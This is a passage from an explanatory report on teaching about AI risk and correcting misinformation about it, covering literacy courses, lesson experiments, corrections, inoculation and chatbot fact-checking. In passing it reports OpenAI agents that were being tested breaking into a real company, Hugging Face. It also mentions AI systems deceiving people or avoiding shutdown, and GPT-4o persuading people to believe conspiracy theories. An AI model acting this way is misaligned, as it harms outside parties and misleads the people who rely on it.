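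One objection is that teaching about AI risk is advocacy however fair the teacher is, because spending a lesson on extinction implies that the topic deserves one. The objection has some merit, since a course that spends ten weeks on loss of control and ten minutes on biased hiring software reflects a judgment about importance that many AI researchers don't share. But every course has to leave things out, and omitting loss of control also reflects a judgment that many researchers would reject.

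Whether organizers are teaching students about AI or running a campaign depends on what they count as success. They are running a campaign if they count how many students leave more worried about AI, or less worried, and teaching if they test whether students can state the best argument against their own opinion and say what evidence would change it.

### The main courses and who pays for them

Both AI companies and safety organizations fund teaching about AI. In July 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised $23 million for an American Federation of Teachers academy that trains schoolteachers to use AI. These companies gain if schools adopt their products. Their funding is public knowledge, so teachers can at least check whether the training covers the products' failures as thoroughly as their uses.

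School and university courses in AI literacy usually cover how AI systems work, where they fail, how to use them well and how they affect society. Short courses tend to concentrate on using chatbots. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested one of the more openly documented courses, a two-hour workshop for French schoolchildren. They published its slides, script and data, so anyone can check what the children learned. The workshop didn't cover catastrophic risk or how to check a chatbot's facts against other sources.

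The University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor launched Elements of AI, a free online course, in 2018. More than a million people have signed up, and the Finnish government paid to translate it into the languages of the European Union. The course explains the technology clearly and names its makers, but it was less fair about disagreement. Its original final chapter engaged in advocacy by dismissing a risk, calling it "naive" to think that a conscious, superintelligent being could emerge by accident from AI research. Many people who worry about superintelligence don't think it would need to be conscious. Baum pointed out a common reply that same year in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, which is that a computer's ability to affect the world matters more than whether it is conscious.

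BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, runs online courses on AI safety in which small groups discuss assigned readings. It publishes its reading lists, so outsiders can check what evidence they include and how many critics. BlueDot's largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, Dustin Moskovitz's organization, and BlueDot openly aims to bring people into work on AI safety. Recruiting is a reasonable purpose for professional training, but it makes the courses a poor choice as someone's only introduction to whether the danger is real.

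Explanatory video channels vary more. Kurzgesagt, a German animation studio with more than 20 million YouTube subscribers, publishes the sources for its videos, and in 2019 it deleted two that no longer met its standards. It has also received money from Open Philanthropy. A ten-minute video has little room for disagreement, and few channels correct old videos.

Funders on both sides of the debate over AI risk have supported training for journalists. Google has supported JournalismAI, a program at the London School of Economics that helps newsrooms use AI. Open Philanthropy has supported the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains reporters and places them at news organizations. The resulting articles aren't necessarily biased, but a news organization that accepts a sponsored reporter should tell readers who the sponsor is.

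Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial of Elements of AI, BlueDot's courses or these programs for journalists. The best evidence comes from much shorter lessons.

### Experiments with short lessons about AI

Clerc and colleagues taught pupils aged 13 to 15 how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Two days later the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

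Fan, Ge and colleagues (*Train Yourself as an LLM*, 2026) had American adults play the part of a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose between responses, including some designed to persuade. They then talked with a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated reason, or promoted particular hotels.

In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) showed Australians without university degrees either an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. The lesson explained that asking for a diagnosis or personal treatment advice is riskier than asking for general information about a disease.

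| | Clerc and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Ayre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | 116 pupils | 274 adults | 592 adults |
| **Comparison group** | Other classes, with no workshop | Adults who watched a video on the history of AI | Adults who saw no lesson |
| **Random assignment** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Time of test** | Two days later | Same session | Right after the lesson |
| **Knowledge** | Not tested | Self-rating of 55.2 out of 70, against 51.4 | 4.1 out of 5 after the animation, against 3.1 |
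| **Judgment** | Followed up in 59% of cases after accepting a poor prompt, against 28% | 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted | Willingness to ask riskier questions 2.4 out of 5 after the animation, against 3.1 |
| **Trust in AI** | No clear change | Fell by similar amounts in both groups | 2.6 out of 5 after the animation, against 3.2 |

The Australian study has the best evidence of increased knowledge, because its questions had right answers. The participants in *Train Yourself as an LLM* rated their own AI literacy, and such ratings can be a poor measure of ability. In the French study, pupils' reported attitudes to AI and familiarity with it had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well they solved the problems.

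The evidence on discernment is mixed. The Australians became less willing to ask ChatGPT risky questions but stayed just as willing to ask safer ones, at about 3.9 out of 5 in every group. Better discernment would produce this pattern, but the lesson had just told them which questions were risky, and people don't always do what they say they will.

The French pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% in the other classes, while the two groups accepted good prompts at similar rates. The workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. But the difference between the groups on a statistical measure of how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones was small enough that it could be due to chance. The workshop may mainly have encouraged pupils to act on doubts they already had. Pupils who attended had slightly higher final scores,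 at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. Some of the difference could have existed before the workshop, since the school's timetable decided which classes attended.

Fan and colleagues found a 42% reduction in the odds that the chatbot would persuade someone, which means a smaller percentage reduction in the number of people persuaded. If half of the comparison group had done what the chatbot wanted, about 37% of the other group would have done so. The chatbot also succeeded less often when it asked for money for Save the Children, and someone who has become more likely to refuse both a real charity and a swindler is no better at telling them apart.

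Among the people who paid something, those who had played the game showed one sign of discernment. They gave the charity an average of $72, compared with $63 in the other group, and paid the chatbot with no stated cause $43, compared with $61. This is weak evidence because it leaves out everyone who refused to pay, and the game may have changed who refused.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes a small experiment with high school students. Some of them read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then all of them solved math puzzles with its suggestions, half of which were wrong. The students followed the wrong suggestions about half the time. Reading the text didn't significantly reduce this, but it did make students ignore more of the correct suggestions.

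A lesson that lowers trust doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In Ayre and colleagues' study, the animation reduced trust in ChatGPT by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The study didn't measure how often ChatGPT answers participants' questions correctly, so we can't tell whether the drop brought their trust closer to its real accuracy. The fall in trust in Fan and colleagues' study is even weaker evidence about the game's effect, because trust fell about as much among people who watched the history video.

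These lessons were also about using chatbots, not judging claims that AI is dangerous. A pupil who has learned to question a chatbot's physics answers may still believe a viral post about AI escaping its makers. None of the experiments measured effects beyond two days.

### Lateral reading and lessons from other subjects

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what others say about its author or publisher. Wineburg and McGrew described it in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), after watching 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites on social and political questions. The historians and students often stayed on a site and judged it by features such as a professional-looking logo. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to search for the organization behind the site. They read less of the original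 page and reached better-founded conclusions in less time.

Schools can teach students to judge online sources better. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and colleagues trained teachers in an American school district to give six 50-minute lessons in government classes. The 271 students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 similar students in regular classes. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because ordinary teachers gave the lessons during the school day. However, the researchers didn't assign students at random, and the material wasn't about AI.

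Lateral reading suits many claims about AI risk. Readers of an article attacking "AI doomers" or predicting extinction usually can't check the technical argument, but in a few minutes they may find out who funds the publisher. They may also find a newer statement from the company involved. The method doesn't show whether the argument is right.

Searching can also mislead people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) reports several experiments in which people were asked to search online about recent news stories. Searching made them more likely to believe the false ones, particularly when the search returned low-quality sources. This is a serious problem for new claims about AI, since the first results may all repeat one post. Lessons in lateral reading should therefore teach people how to choose among search results and how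 to tell whether several articles have the same origin.

Chatbots make this harder because they can combine several sources into one answer. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, observed and interviewed 30 adults who used a search engine and generative AI to look into disputes involving science. With AI, the participants often checked whether it had summarized its sources accurately instead of whether independent sources agreed, but an accurate summary of a bad source is still misleading. According to *Who says that’s true?*, an account of the study from the researchers' university, Technion, almost nobody asked the chatbot for evidence or why it had chosen those sources. The study is too small to show how common these habits are, but lessons could usefully address them.

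Teaching people to trust science won't necessarily protect them from misinformation. O’Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) ran four experiments with a total of 1,991 Americans, using false claims about a fictional virus created as a weapon and about genetically modified food causing cancer. People who trusted science were more likely to believe and share the false claims when the claims contained scientific references. Reminding participants to evaluate evidence critically reduced their belief in the claims, but reminding them to trust science didn't. A false claim about AI could likewise be more convincing if it came with a research paper, particularly to people who trust university researchers.

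Health education has also had some encouraging results. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a randomized trial by Ringle and Jensen-Doss of 250 American parents. A short, story-based podcast improved the parents' critical thinking about health claims and made them more likely to prefer treatments supported by evidence. The review also reports that 483 people were better at identifying health misinformation after watching a video made for WhatsApp users. The evidence for the video is weaker because the evaluation compared the same people before and after, and people can do better on a second test simply because they have already taken the first.

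### Whether knowledge makes people more cautious about AI

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more eager to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups to predict the relationship, and 64% to 74% of each group gave this answer. All 36 executives they asked at a large European insurance company said they would aim AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

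Their seven studies generally found the opposite. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI, then rated how much they would rely on a chatbot to write four assignments, from 1 (not using it at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student who got ten more questions right would give a rating about half a point lower. Among 401 adults in another study, those who knew less about AI reported using it more often.

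Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem may feel awe when it does, and so want to use it. In line with this, the relationship reversed for tasks that people don't consider distinctly human, with people who knew more about AI being more willing to use it.

In Tully and colleagues' study of 1,000 people recruited online, those who knew less about AI were slightly more open to AI products but also more afraid of AI's effect on humanity. The Future of Life Institute's survey seems to show the opposite about fear, because its high scorers were the most likely to call extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI. But the institute tested people on whether AI can already deceive people or avoid being shut down, while Tully and colleagues asked more about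 how AI works and where people encounter it. A course could therefore raise or lower students' fears depending on which facts it covers.

The title of a study of health decisions, *When ignorance induces reliance* (2026), suggests that people who know less about generative AI rely on it more. If that were also true for questions about AI risk, the people least able to notice a chatbot's mistakes would be the most likely to accept them.

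#### Why a course might not have the same effect

These results don't show what would happen if the less knowledgeable people took a course. A careful person may be more likely both to learn how AI works and to refuse to let it write an essay. A careless person who was taught the same facts might learn them and still use AI the same way.

Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries and found that people were less receptive to AI where more of the population had AI skills, jobs or training. The relationship shrank by about 40% when the researchers adjusted for the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. The rest might reflect AI literacy or some other unmeasured difference.

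Knowledge gained over years in a technical job may also affect people differently from knowledge gained in an afternoon. Lessons made people more cautious in the experiments by Fan and colleagues and by Ayre and colleagues, as the correlations would suggest. But caution helps only when it is selective, and the students in Puppart and Aru's study became less willing to accept correct answers.

If lessons do reduce AI's appeal, companies have an incentive not to teach customers how it works. Tully and colleagues suggest that businesses may benefit from marketing AI to people who know less about it, and warn that demystifying AI could make it less attractive. In the abstract of an in-press version, listed by Longoni's university, they added that keeping an "aura of magic" around AI could help adoption. Their advice is about marketing, but it gives schools a reason to look closely at what company-funded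 courses leave out.

### Who signs up and who finishes

Voluntary courses are hard to evaluate because the people who choose them differ from those who don't. Someone who applies for an AI safety course probably already thinks the danger is serious enough to spend several weeks reading about, so graduates may be more worried than the public even if the course had no effect on them.

Comparing students' answers before and after a course can mislead, because some students drop out. Suppose 100 people start a course, and 40 of them think AI is very dangerous. Of these 40, 30 finish. The other 60 find the material less convincing, and only 15 finish. The share who think AI is very dangerous rises from 40% at the start to 67% among the 45 who finish, even though nobody has changed their mind. The organizers can avoid this mistake by comparing each finisher's first and last answers, but they still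 won't know how the course affected the 55 who left.

When a course has more applicants than places, the organizers can run a fairer test by choosing at random who starts now and who goes on a six-month waiting list. They then test everyone, including dropouts, before the second group begins. The difference between the groups shows the course's effect on applicants, but not its likely effect on people who would never apply, such as the respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey who had never used AI and trusted no one for guidance on its safety.

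Studies of lessons that students didn't choose can also lose participants. In the French study, the researchers excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were weaker or less interested than their classmates, excluding them would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

### Teaching prominent people first

Baum proposed starting with people who could pass accurate information on to an existing audience, such as scholars, journalists and celebrities. He acknowledged that they are busy and hard to reach, and that those already spreading misinformation may be hard to persuade. He therefore suggested that approaching people who haven't made up their minds may be more productive.

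Baum's model was an effort to teach American television weather forecasters about climate change. Forecasters are the main source of environmental science for many viewers, but meteorologists had traditionally been more skeptical about global warming than most other earth scientists. Baum compared them to AI researchers who build systems for narrow tasks. Journalists ask both groups for their opinions, even though a forecaster who knows about next week's weather isn't necessarily an expert on the climate in fifty years, and someone who builds image-recognition software isn't necessarily an expert on superintelligence.

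The best-known program, Climate Matters, began in 2010 with one forecaster, Jim Gandy, at the TV station WLTX in Columbia, South Carolina. Researchers and the nonprofit Climate Central gave him short reports connecting local weather to climate change. *Climate Change Education through TV Weathercasts* (Zhao, Maibach and colleagues, 2014) evaluated the first year by surveying local viewers before and after it. WLTX's viewers came to understand climate change better than viewers of competing stations did. But people choose which station to watch, so the groups could have differed in other ways.

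Feygina and colleagues (2020) addressed that problem with a randomized experiment, *Localized Climate Reporting by TV Weathercasters Enhances Public Understanding of Climate Change as a Local Problem*. About 1,200 viewers in Chicago and Miami watched a well-known local forecaster present either three climate reports or three ordinary weather reports. In a survey afterward, those who saw the climate reports were more likely to understand that climate change is happening, that humans cause it and that it harms their own area. This is good evidence that forecasters can teach viewers, at least in the short term. It doesn't show that training changes the minds of skeptical forecasters, because forecasters volunteer for such programs.

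The model only partly fits AI. Climate scientists agree on the causes of global warming, so the program's organizers knew what to teach. AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so training journalists to present either side's forecast as settled would spread misinformation. A program about AI could still teach settled facts, such as what happened at Hugging Face and what the AI Impacts survey asked. Baum also suggested directing journalists toward questions with two serious sides, such as how far governments should regulate AI. Doing so would satisfy journalists' wish for balance without making documented facts look doubtful.

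Many AI researchers could be harder to teach than weather forecasters, partly because they already regard themselves as experts. Baum thought some AI researchers rejected claims about superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding when earlier promises failed. It may be better to start with journalists, since Adams and colleagues found that headlines were more accurate when press releases were accurate. A program could train a random half of the reporters who apply. Fact-checkers who don't know which reporters were trained could then compare the articles both groups write over the next year.

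## How false claims are corrected

Even well-trained journalists will miss some false claims. A correction usually makes people believe a false claim less, but it rarely removes all of the claim's influence. Some methods of correction also make people doubt true claims.

### Why a retracted claim keeps its influence

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of short reports about a fictional warehouse fire. An early report blamed carelessly stored volatile chemicals. A later one retracted this, saying no such chemicals had been there. Participants acknowledged the retraction, but when they had to explain details of the fire, such as explosions, many still named the chemicals. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, it can happen even when people clearly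 remember the correction.

Researchers measure how well a retraction works by comparing people who read a false claim and then its retraction with people who never read the claim. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that a retraction typically makes people rely on the claim less, but they often still rely on it more than people who never saw it.

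*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes two possible explanations for why people keep relying on a false claim after it is corrected. The claim and its correction may compete in memory, so that sometimes only the claim comes to mind. Or people may build a mental model of the event, and the retraction leaves a gap in that model. For example, if people are told that chemicals caused a fire and the claim is then retracted, the fire no longer has a cause, so they keep using the one they know is wrong. *The continued influence effect and situation models*, from 2026, reports evidence that people fail to update the model, though memory may also play a part.

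Correcting the story of the drone that "killed its operator" can leave a similar gap in readers' understanding. Readers who learn only that the US Air Force never ran the simulation may wonder why a colonel described it, and some may suspect a cover-up. They also need to hear that he was describing a thought experiment and misspoke.

### Corrections that supply another explanation

Johnson and Seifert found that people mentioned the chemicals less often when the correction offered a different cause, such as arson. In 2010 Ullrich Ecker and colleagues combined an alternative cause with a detailed warning about the continued influence effect. People relied on the false claim less than after the warning alone, but they still relied on it to some extent.

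Two reviews found that corrections work but differed on how much the false claim still influences people afterward. Chan and colleagues (2017) measured effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The review found large effects of correction, with a *d* of 1.14 to 1.33, but also a large remaining influence of the false claim, at 0.75 to 1.06. More detailed corrections had larger effects but were also associated with more remaining influence. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) reviewed 32 studies and found a much smaller remaining influence, a correlation of 0.05.

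Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, and worse after a delay or when the claim had been repeated many times. The story that AI had hacked the National Security Agency started with a journalist's quotation. That journalist was a good person to correct it, but the clarification came a week late. A useful correction would also have explained that the agency's own testers had let the model in.

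Longer explanations can help correct false claims if people will read them. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum recommends refutational text, which explains in detail why a claim is wrong, what is true and how we know. A review of science teaching found that this was the most effective way to correct students' misconceptions. Baum thought it would work better for AI researchers and other attentive audiences than for people who hear a passing remark on television.

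Baum also suggested affirming what people value before contradicting them. For example, someone correcting an AI researcher who fears for the field's reputation could first acknowledge the field's achievements. This is plausible, but Baum had no trial testing it on claims about AI.

Baum advised against saying "X is false" because of evidence for a "backfire effect," in which a correction strengthens the false belief. Wood and Porter (2019) later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire. People who correct claims about AI can therefore say plainly that a claim is false, as long as they also say what is true.

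It is less clear how long the effects of corrections last. In a 2021 study of fact-checks in four countries, Porter and Wood still detected most of the effects more than two weeks later. But in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues found that the effects they produced in the United States were gone after one week.

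### How to measure success

Hoes and colleagues showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong either fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation, news coverage of misinformation, or none of these. In the United States and Poland, most of the materials reduced belief in both false and true claims, a side effect that would have been missed if the study had measured only belief in false ones.

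Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, separates discernment from a general readiness to believe. Let *H* be the share of true claims that people believe and *F* the share of false claims they believe. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. Then:

*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

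*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

A higher *d'* means better discernment. A negative *c* means people lean toward believing claims, and a positive *c* means they lean toward disbelieving them.

Suppose an organization tests people before and after a workshop on false claims about AI.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims believed (*H*) | 80% | 65% |
| False claims believed (*F*) | 40% | 23% |
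| Discernment (*d'*) | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Readiness to believe (*c*) | −0.29 | +0.18 |

The workshop mainly made people more doubtful of claims in general, and barely changed their ability to tell true ones from false ones. The organization could still truthfully advertise that the workshop cut belief in false claims by more than two-fifths.

Whether extra doubt helps people depends on how much of what they read is true. If half of 100 claims are true, the workshop raises the number that people judge correctly from 70 to 71. If 90 of the 100 are true, the number falls from 78 to about 66, because people reject many more true claims.

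Subtracting *F* from *H*, which seems simpler than using *d'*, can make people look more discerning when they have only become more doubtful. For example, people might believe 94% of true claims and 67% of false ones, a gap of 27 percentage points. If they became more doubtful without getting better at telling the claims apart, they might believe 71% and 29%, a gap of 42 points, but *d'* would be about 1.1 both times. Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, and colleagues showed that comparing average ratings can mislead researchers in this way. They recommend the area under the curve, which is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. It needs fewer assumptions than *d'*, but it requires ratings on a scale rather than yes-or-no answers.

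### Warning people in advance

Psychologists use "inoculation" to mean warning people about misinformation before they encounter it. The warning can cover a specific claim or a technique, such as using emotional language to mislead. Baum suggested telling people in advance that projects to build artificial general intelligence exist, and perhaps why some writers deny that they do. Explaining the motive is riskier, because a guess about why a skeptic is wrong can be false too.

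#### How long the effect lasts

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, people read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about the cause of global warming. On its own, the petition lowered participants' average estimate of how many scientists agree from 84% to 80%. Among people who had just read a warning about the petition, the estimate rose from 85% to 92%.

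Another experiment tested Bad News, an online game in which players spread invented misinformation to learn how it works.

| Size of the effect (*d*) | Right away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a repeat at 8 or 9 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the petition | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

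People who remembered more of the warning resisted the petition better, and repeating the text improved their memory of it. However, the advantage of the repeated text over a single reading was too small to be sure of. Short videos also remained effective for up to a month.

#### Whether warnings create discernment or doubt

The result for Bad News comes from ratings of misleading posts, so it can't show whether players had become better judges or just more suspicious. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. When the true and false items were comparable, players got no better at telling them apart and instead called more items of both kinds false.

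Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, examined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and reached the opposite conclusion. Games and videos both improved discernment without making people more doubtful in general. This is the stronger evidence because it covers far more people and separates discernment from doubt. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the paper, helped develop Bad News, so it would be useful for an independent team to repeat the analysis.

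Any improvement from psychological inoculation is probably small. An earlier review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, estimated it at *d* = 0.20 and found no clear effect on people's intention to share misinformation. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one warning made people slightly better at recognizing false arguments for delaying climate action (*d* = 0.11) but didn't noticeably change their judgments of other statements.

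*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 statement by the American Psychological Association, suggests that some of the general skepticism researchers have found may come from the design of their studies. People who see mostly false claims in a study may reasonably start to expect them.

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used AI to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined. About 65% of the claims appealed to authority and 30% to fear. The team taught these strategies to some of 749 American adults and, to prevent excess doubt, reminded them that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false.

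Participants then rated true and false claims from 1 to 7. The training did not significantly widen the average gap between ratings of the two. It widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics but made almost no difference for familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same, although participants saw almost twice as many false claims as true ones.

The reminder may be important, because when Guo and colleagues taught the strategies to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without it, the model became worse at separating true claims from false ones because it trusted the true ones less. People did not react this way, but accurate warnings about AI risk also cite authorities and cause fear, so a reader who treats those features as signs of a lie will reject them.

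A warning about AI misinformation could teach people to ask whether a dramatic event happened only in a test. Asking this would have exposed the story of the National Security Agency breach. It could also mislead people about the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents were taking a test but broke into a real company. The warning would therefore need examples of events that stayed within a test and events that began in a test but had effects outside it.

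#### Why general doubt is costly

When judging news, people already err slightly on the side of doubt. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) reviewed 67 papers covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. In 298 of 303 comparisons, people rated true news as more accurate than false news. In 203 of them, they made more errors by doubting true news than by believing false news.

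Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting a truth can do more harm than accepting a falsehood. Someone who wrongly rejects the evidence for COVID vaccines may go unvaccinated, whereas the false belief that 5G towers cause COVID has mostly led to damaged towers. A company that dismisses the Hugging Face attack as a stunt might leave its own systems open to AI agents. Believing the false story about the National Security Agency would probably do the same company less harm, because the precautions it prompted could still be useful. Believing every warning would also do harm, because false alarms can lead to bad laws and needless fear.

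### Notes written by users

X lets volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and a simple majority isn't enough to publish it. The software models each rating as:

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is the part of the rating that comes from the rater and the note sharing a viewpoint. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. X's published rules have set the usual threshold for showing a note at an *i*ₙ of about 0.4. A note that only one side likes gets a high *f*ₙ and a low *i*ₙ, so it stays hidden.

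Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that after a Community Note appeared on a post on X, the post received 46% fewer reposts than expected without one. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, because most sharing had happened before the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues (2024) had earlier found no clear evidence that introducing the notes reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, which they also attributed to the delay.

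Alarming posts about AI can spread quickly. By the evening after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, his first post had about two-thirds of the views it would have after five days. If such a post contained a false claim, a corrective note that took a day to appear would miss most of the audience.

Notes also suit some claims better than others. Volunteers with different politics could agree that the headline about Coxon's "3 years" at Anthropic was wrong. They are less likely to agree on a note about the probability of extinction, and they shouldn't publish one that treats either side's forecast as settled. The viewpoints that the software detects mostly follow ordinary politics, so a note approved by both left and right may not have the support of both sides of the AI debate.

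### Messages about what experts agree on

People often misjudge how far climate scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) compared about 3,500 people who read a message about this agreement with a similar number who did not. The message brought estimates of the agreement closer to the truth (*d* = 0.47). It had much smaller effects on people's own beliefs about climate change (*d* of 0.10 or less) and did not directly increase support for public action.

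Publicizing expert consensus can correct false claims only when a consensus exists. Baum wrote in 2018 that experts on superintelligence had little consensus to publicize, and that they should first build one by improving their analysis, not by seeking agreement for its own sake.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the best guide to what experts now agree on. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could cause human extinction, and Thomas Dietterich, who thought many of the AI Impacts survey's questions were slanted toward doom.

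| Subject | What the writers treat as established | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | AI's abilities are improving quickly but unevenly | Whether progress to 2030 will slow, continue or speed up |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI | Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more |
| Biological weapons | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How much the difficulty of getting materials still protects people |
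| Jobs | AI will probably automate many kinds of mental work | Whether new jobs will make up for the losses |
| Loss of control | The systems of late 2025 could not cause it | How likely it is with future systems, and how bad it would be |

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Some experts find outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the abilities this would require or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. It would therefore be false to claim that experts agree AI will destroy humanity, or that they agree it won't. An accurate message could say that experts disagree about extinction but agree that criminals already use AI.

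Even an accurate message of this kind has limits. The report summarizes research rather than taking a vote, and a disclaimer says it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor. Its reviewers included employees of AI companies. The report covers only evidence published before December 2025. At that time, researchers had seen early forms of the relevant behavior in laboratory tests, and agents tended to fail at long tasks. Seven months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company. The attack doesn't seem to meet the definition of loss of control, but it is a reason to give the report's date when quoting its reassurance about current systems.

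Nobody seems to have tested whether hearing that experts disagree about AI makes people's beliefs more accurate. It might correct false certainty, or it might lead people to conclude that nobody knows anything.

### Chatbots as correctors

Unlike a note or an article, a chatbot can answer the reasons a particular person gives for a belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three exchanges. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

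This approach might help someone who dismisses the Hugging Face attack. A chatbot could point to Hugging Face's own earlier report if the person thinks OpenAI staged the attack, or to the server logs if the person objects that software can't have intentions.

Language models can also spread false claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its arguments for the theories. A later conversation could also reverse the increase in belief.

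Chatbots also repeat falsehoods without such instructions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten leading AI tools about false claims in the news. The share of answers containing false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. By then the tools could search the web and had stopped declining to answer, so they sometimes relied on bad sources. Some of the questions assumed the false claim was true or tried to get around the tools' safeguards, so 35% is not an error rate for ordinary use. The tested models are also out of date.

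For *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam spent a week in January 2026 collecting the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. They searched for "chemtrails," the theory that aircraft trails are secret weather modification, and for claims that "15-minute cities," which put shops and services near people's homes, are a plan for surveillance. The summaries mostly rejected the theories, though often without explaining why. But 12.5% of those about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The summaries about chemtrails, the older theory, were better. Searches worded as if the user believed the theory produced noticeably different answers.

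Both weaknesses matter for AI risk, where many false claims are new and a worried person may ask a question that assumes the worst. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest when ChatGPT explains what OpenAI's agents did, which it doesn't have when ChatGPT explains aircraft trails. People can reduce this problem by asking for the original documents and comparing the accounts of OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR. On unresolved questions, a chatbot should explain the disagreement instead of trying to talk anyone out of their view.

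### Baum's other proposals

Baum preferred to stop misinformation before it spread, because some of its influence remains after it is corrected. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* proposes four ways to do this besides education. Baum called the ideas for prevention more speculative than those for correction, because few researchers had studied prevention.

#### Reputational costs

Public figures may be more careful if false claims damage their reputations. In an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, some American state legislators received letters warning them that fact-checkers could harm their reputations and chances of re-election. These legislators were less likely than others to make false statements afterward. Baum thought this approach could work well against false claims about superintelligence, because many of the people who discuss it are scholars. One slogan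 he suggested was "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI."

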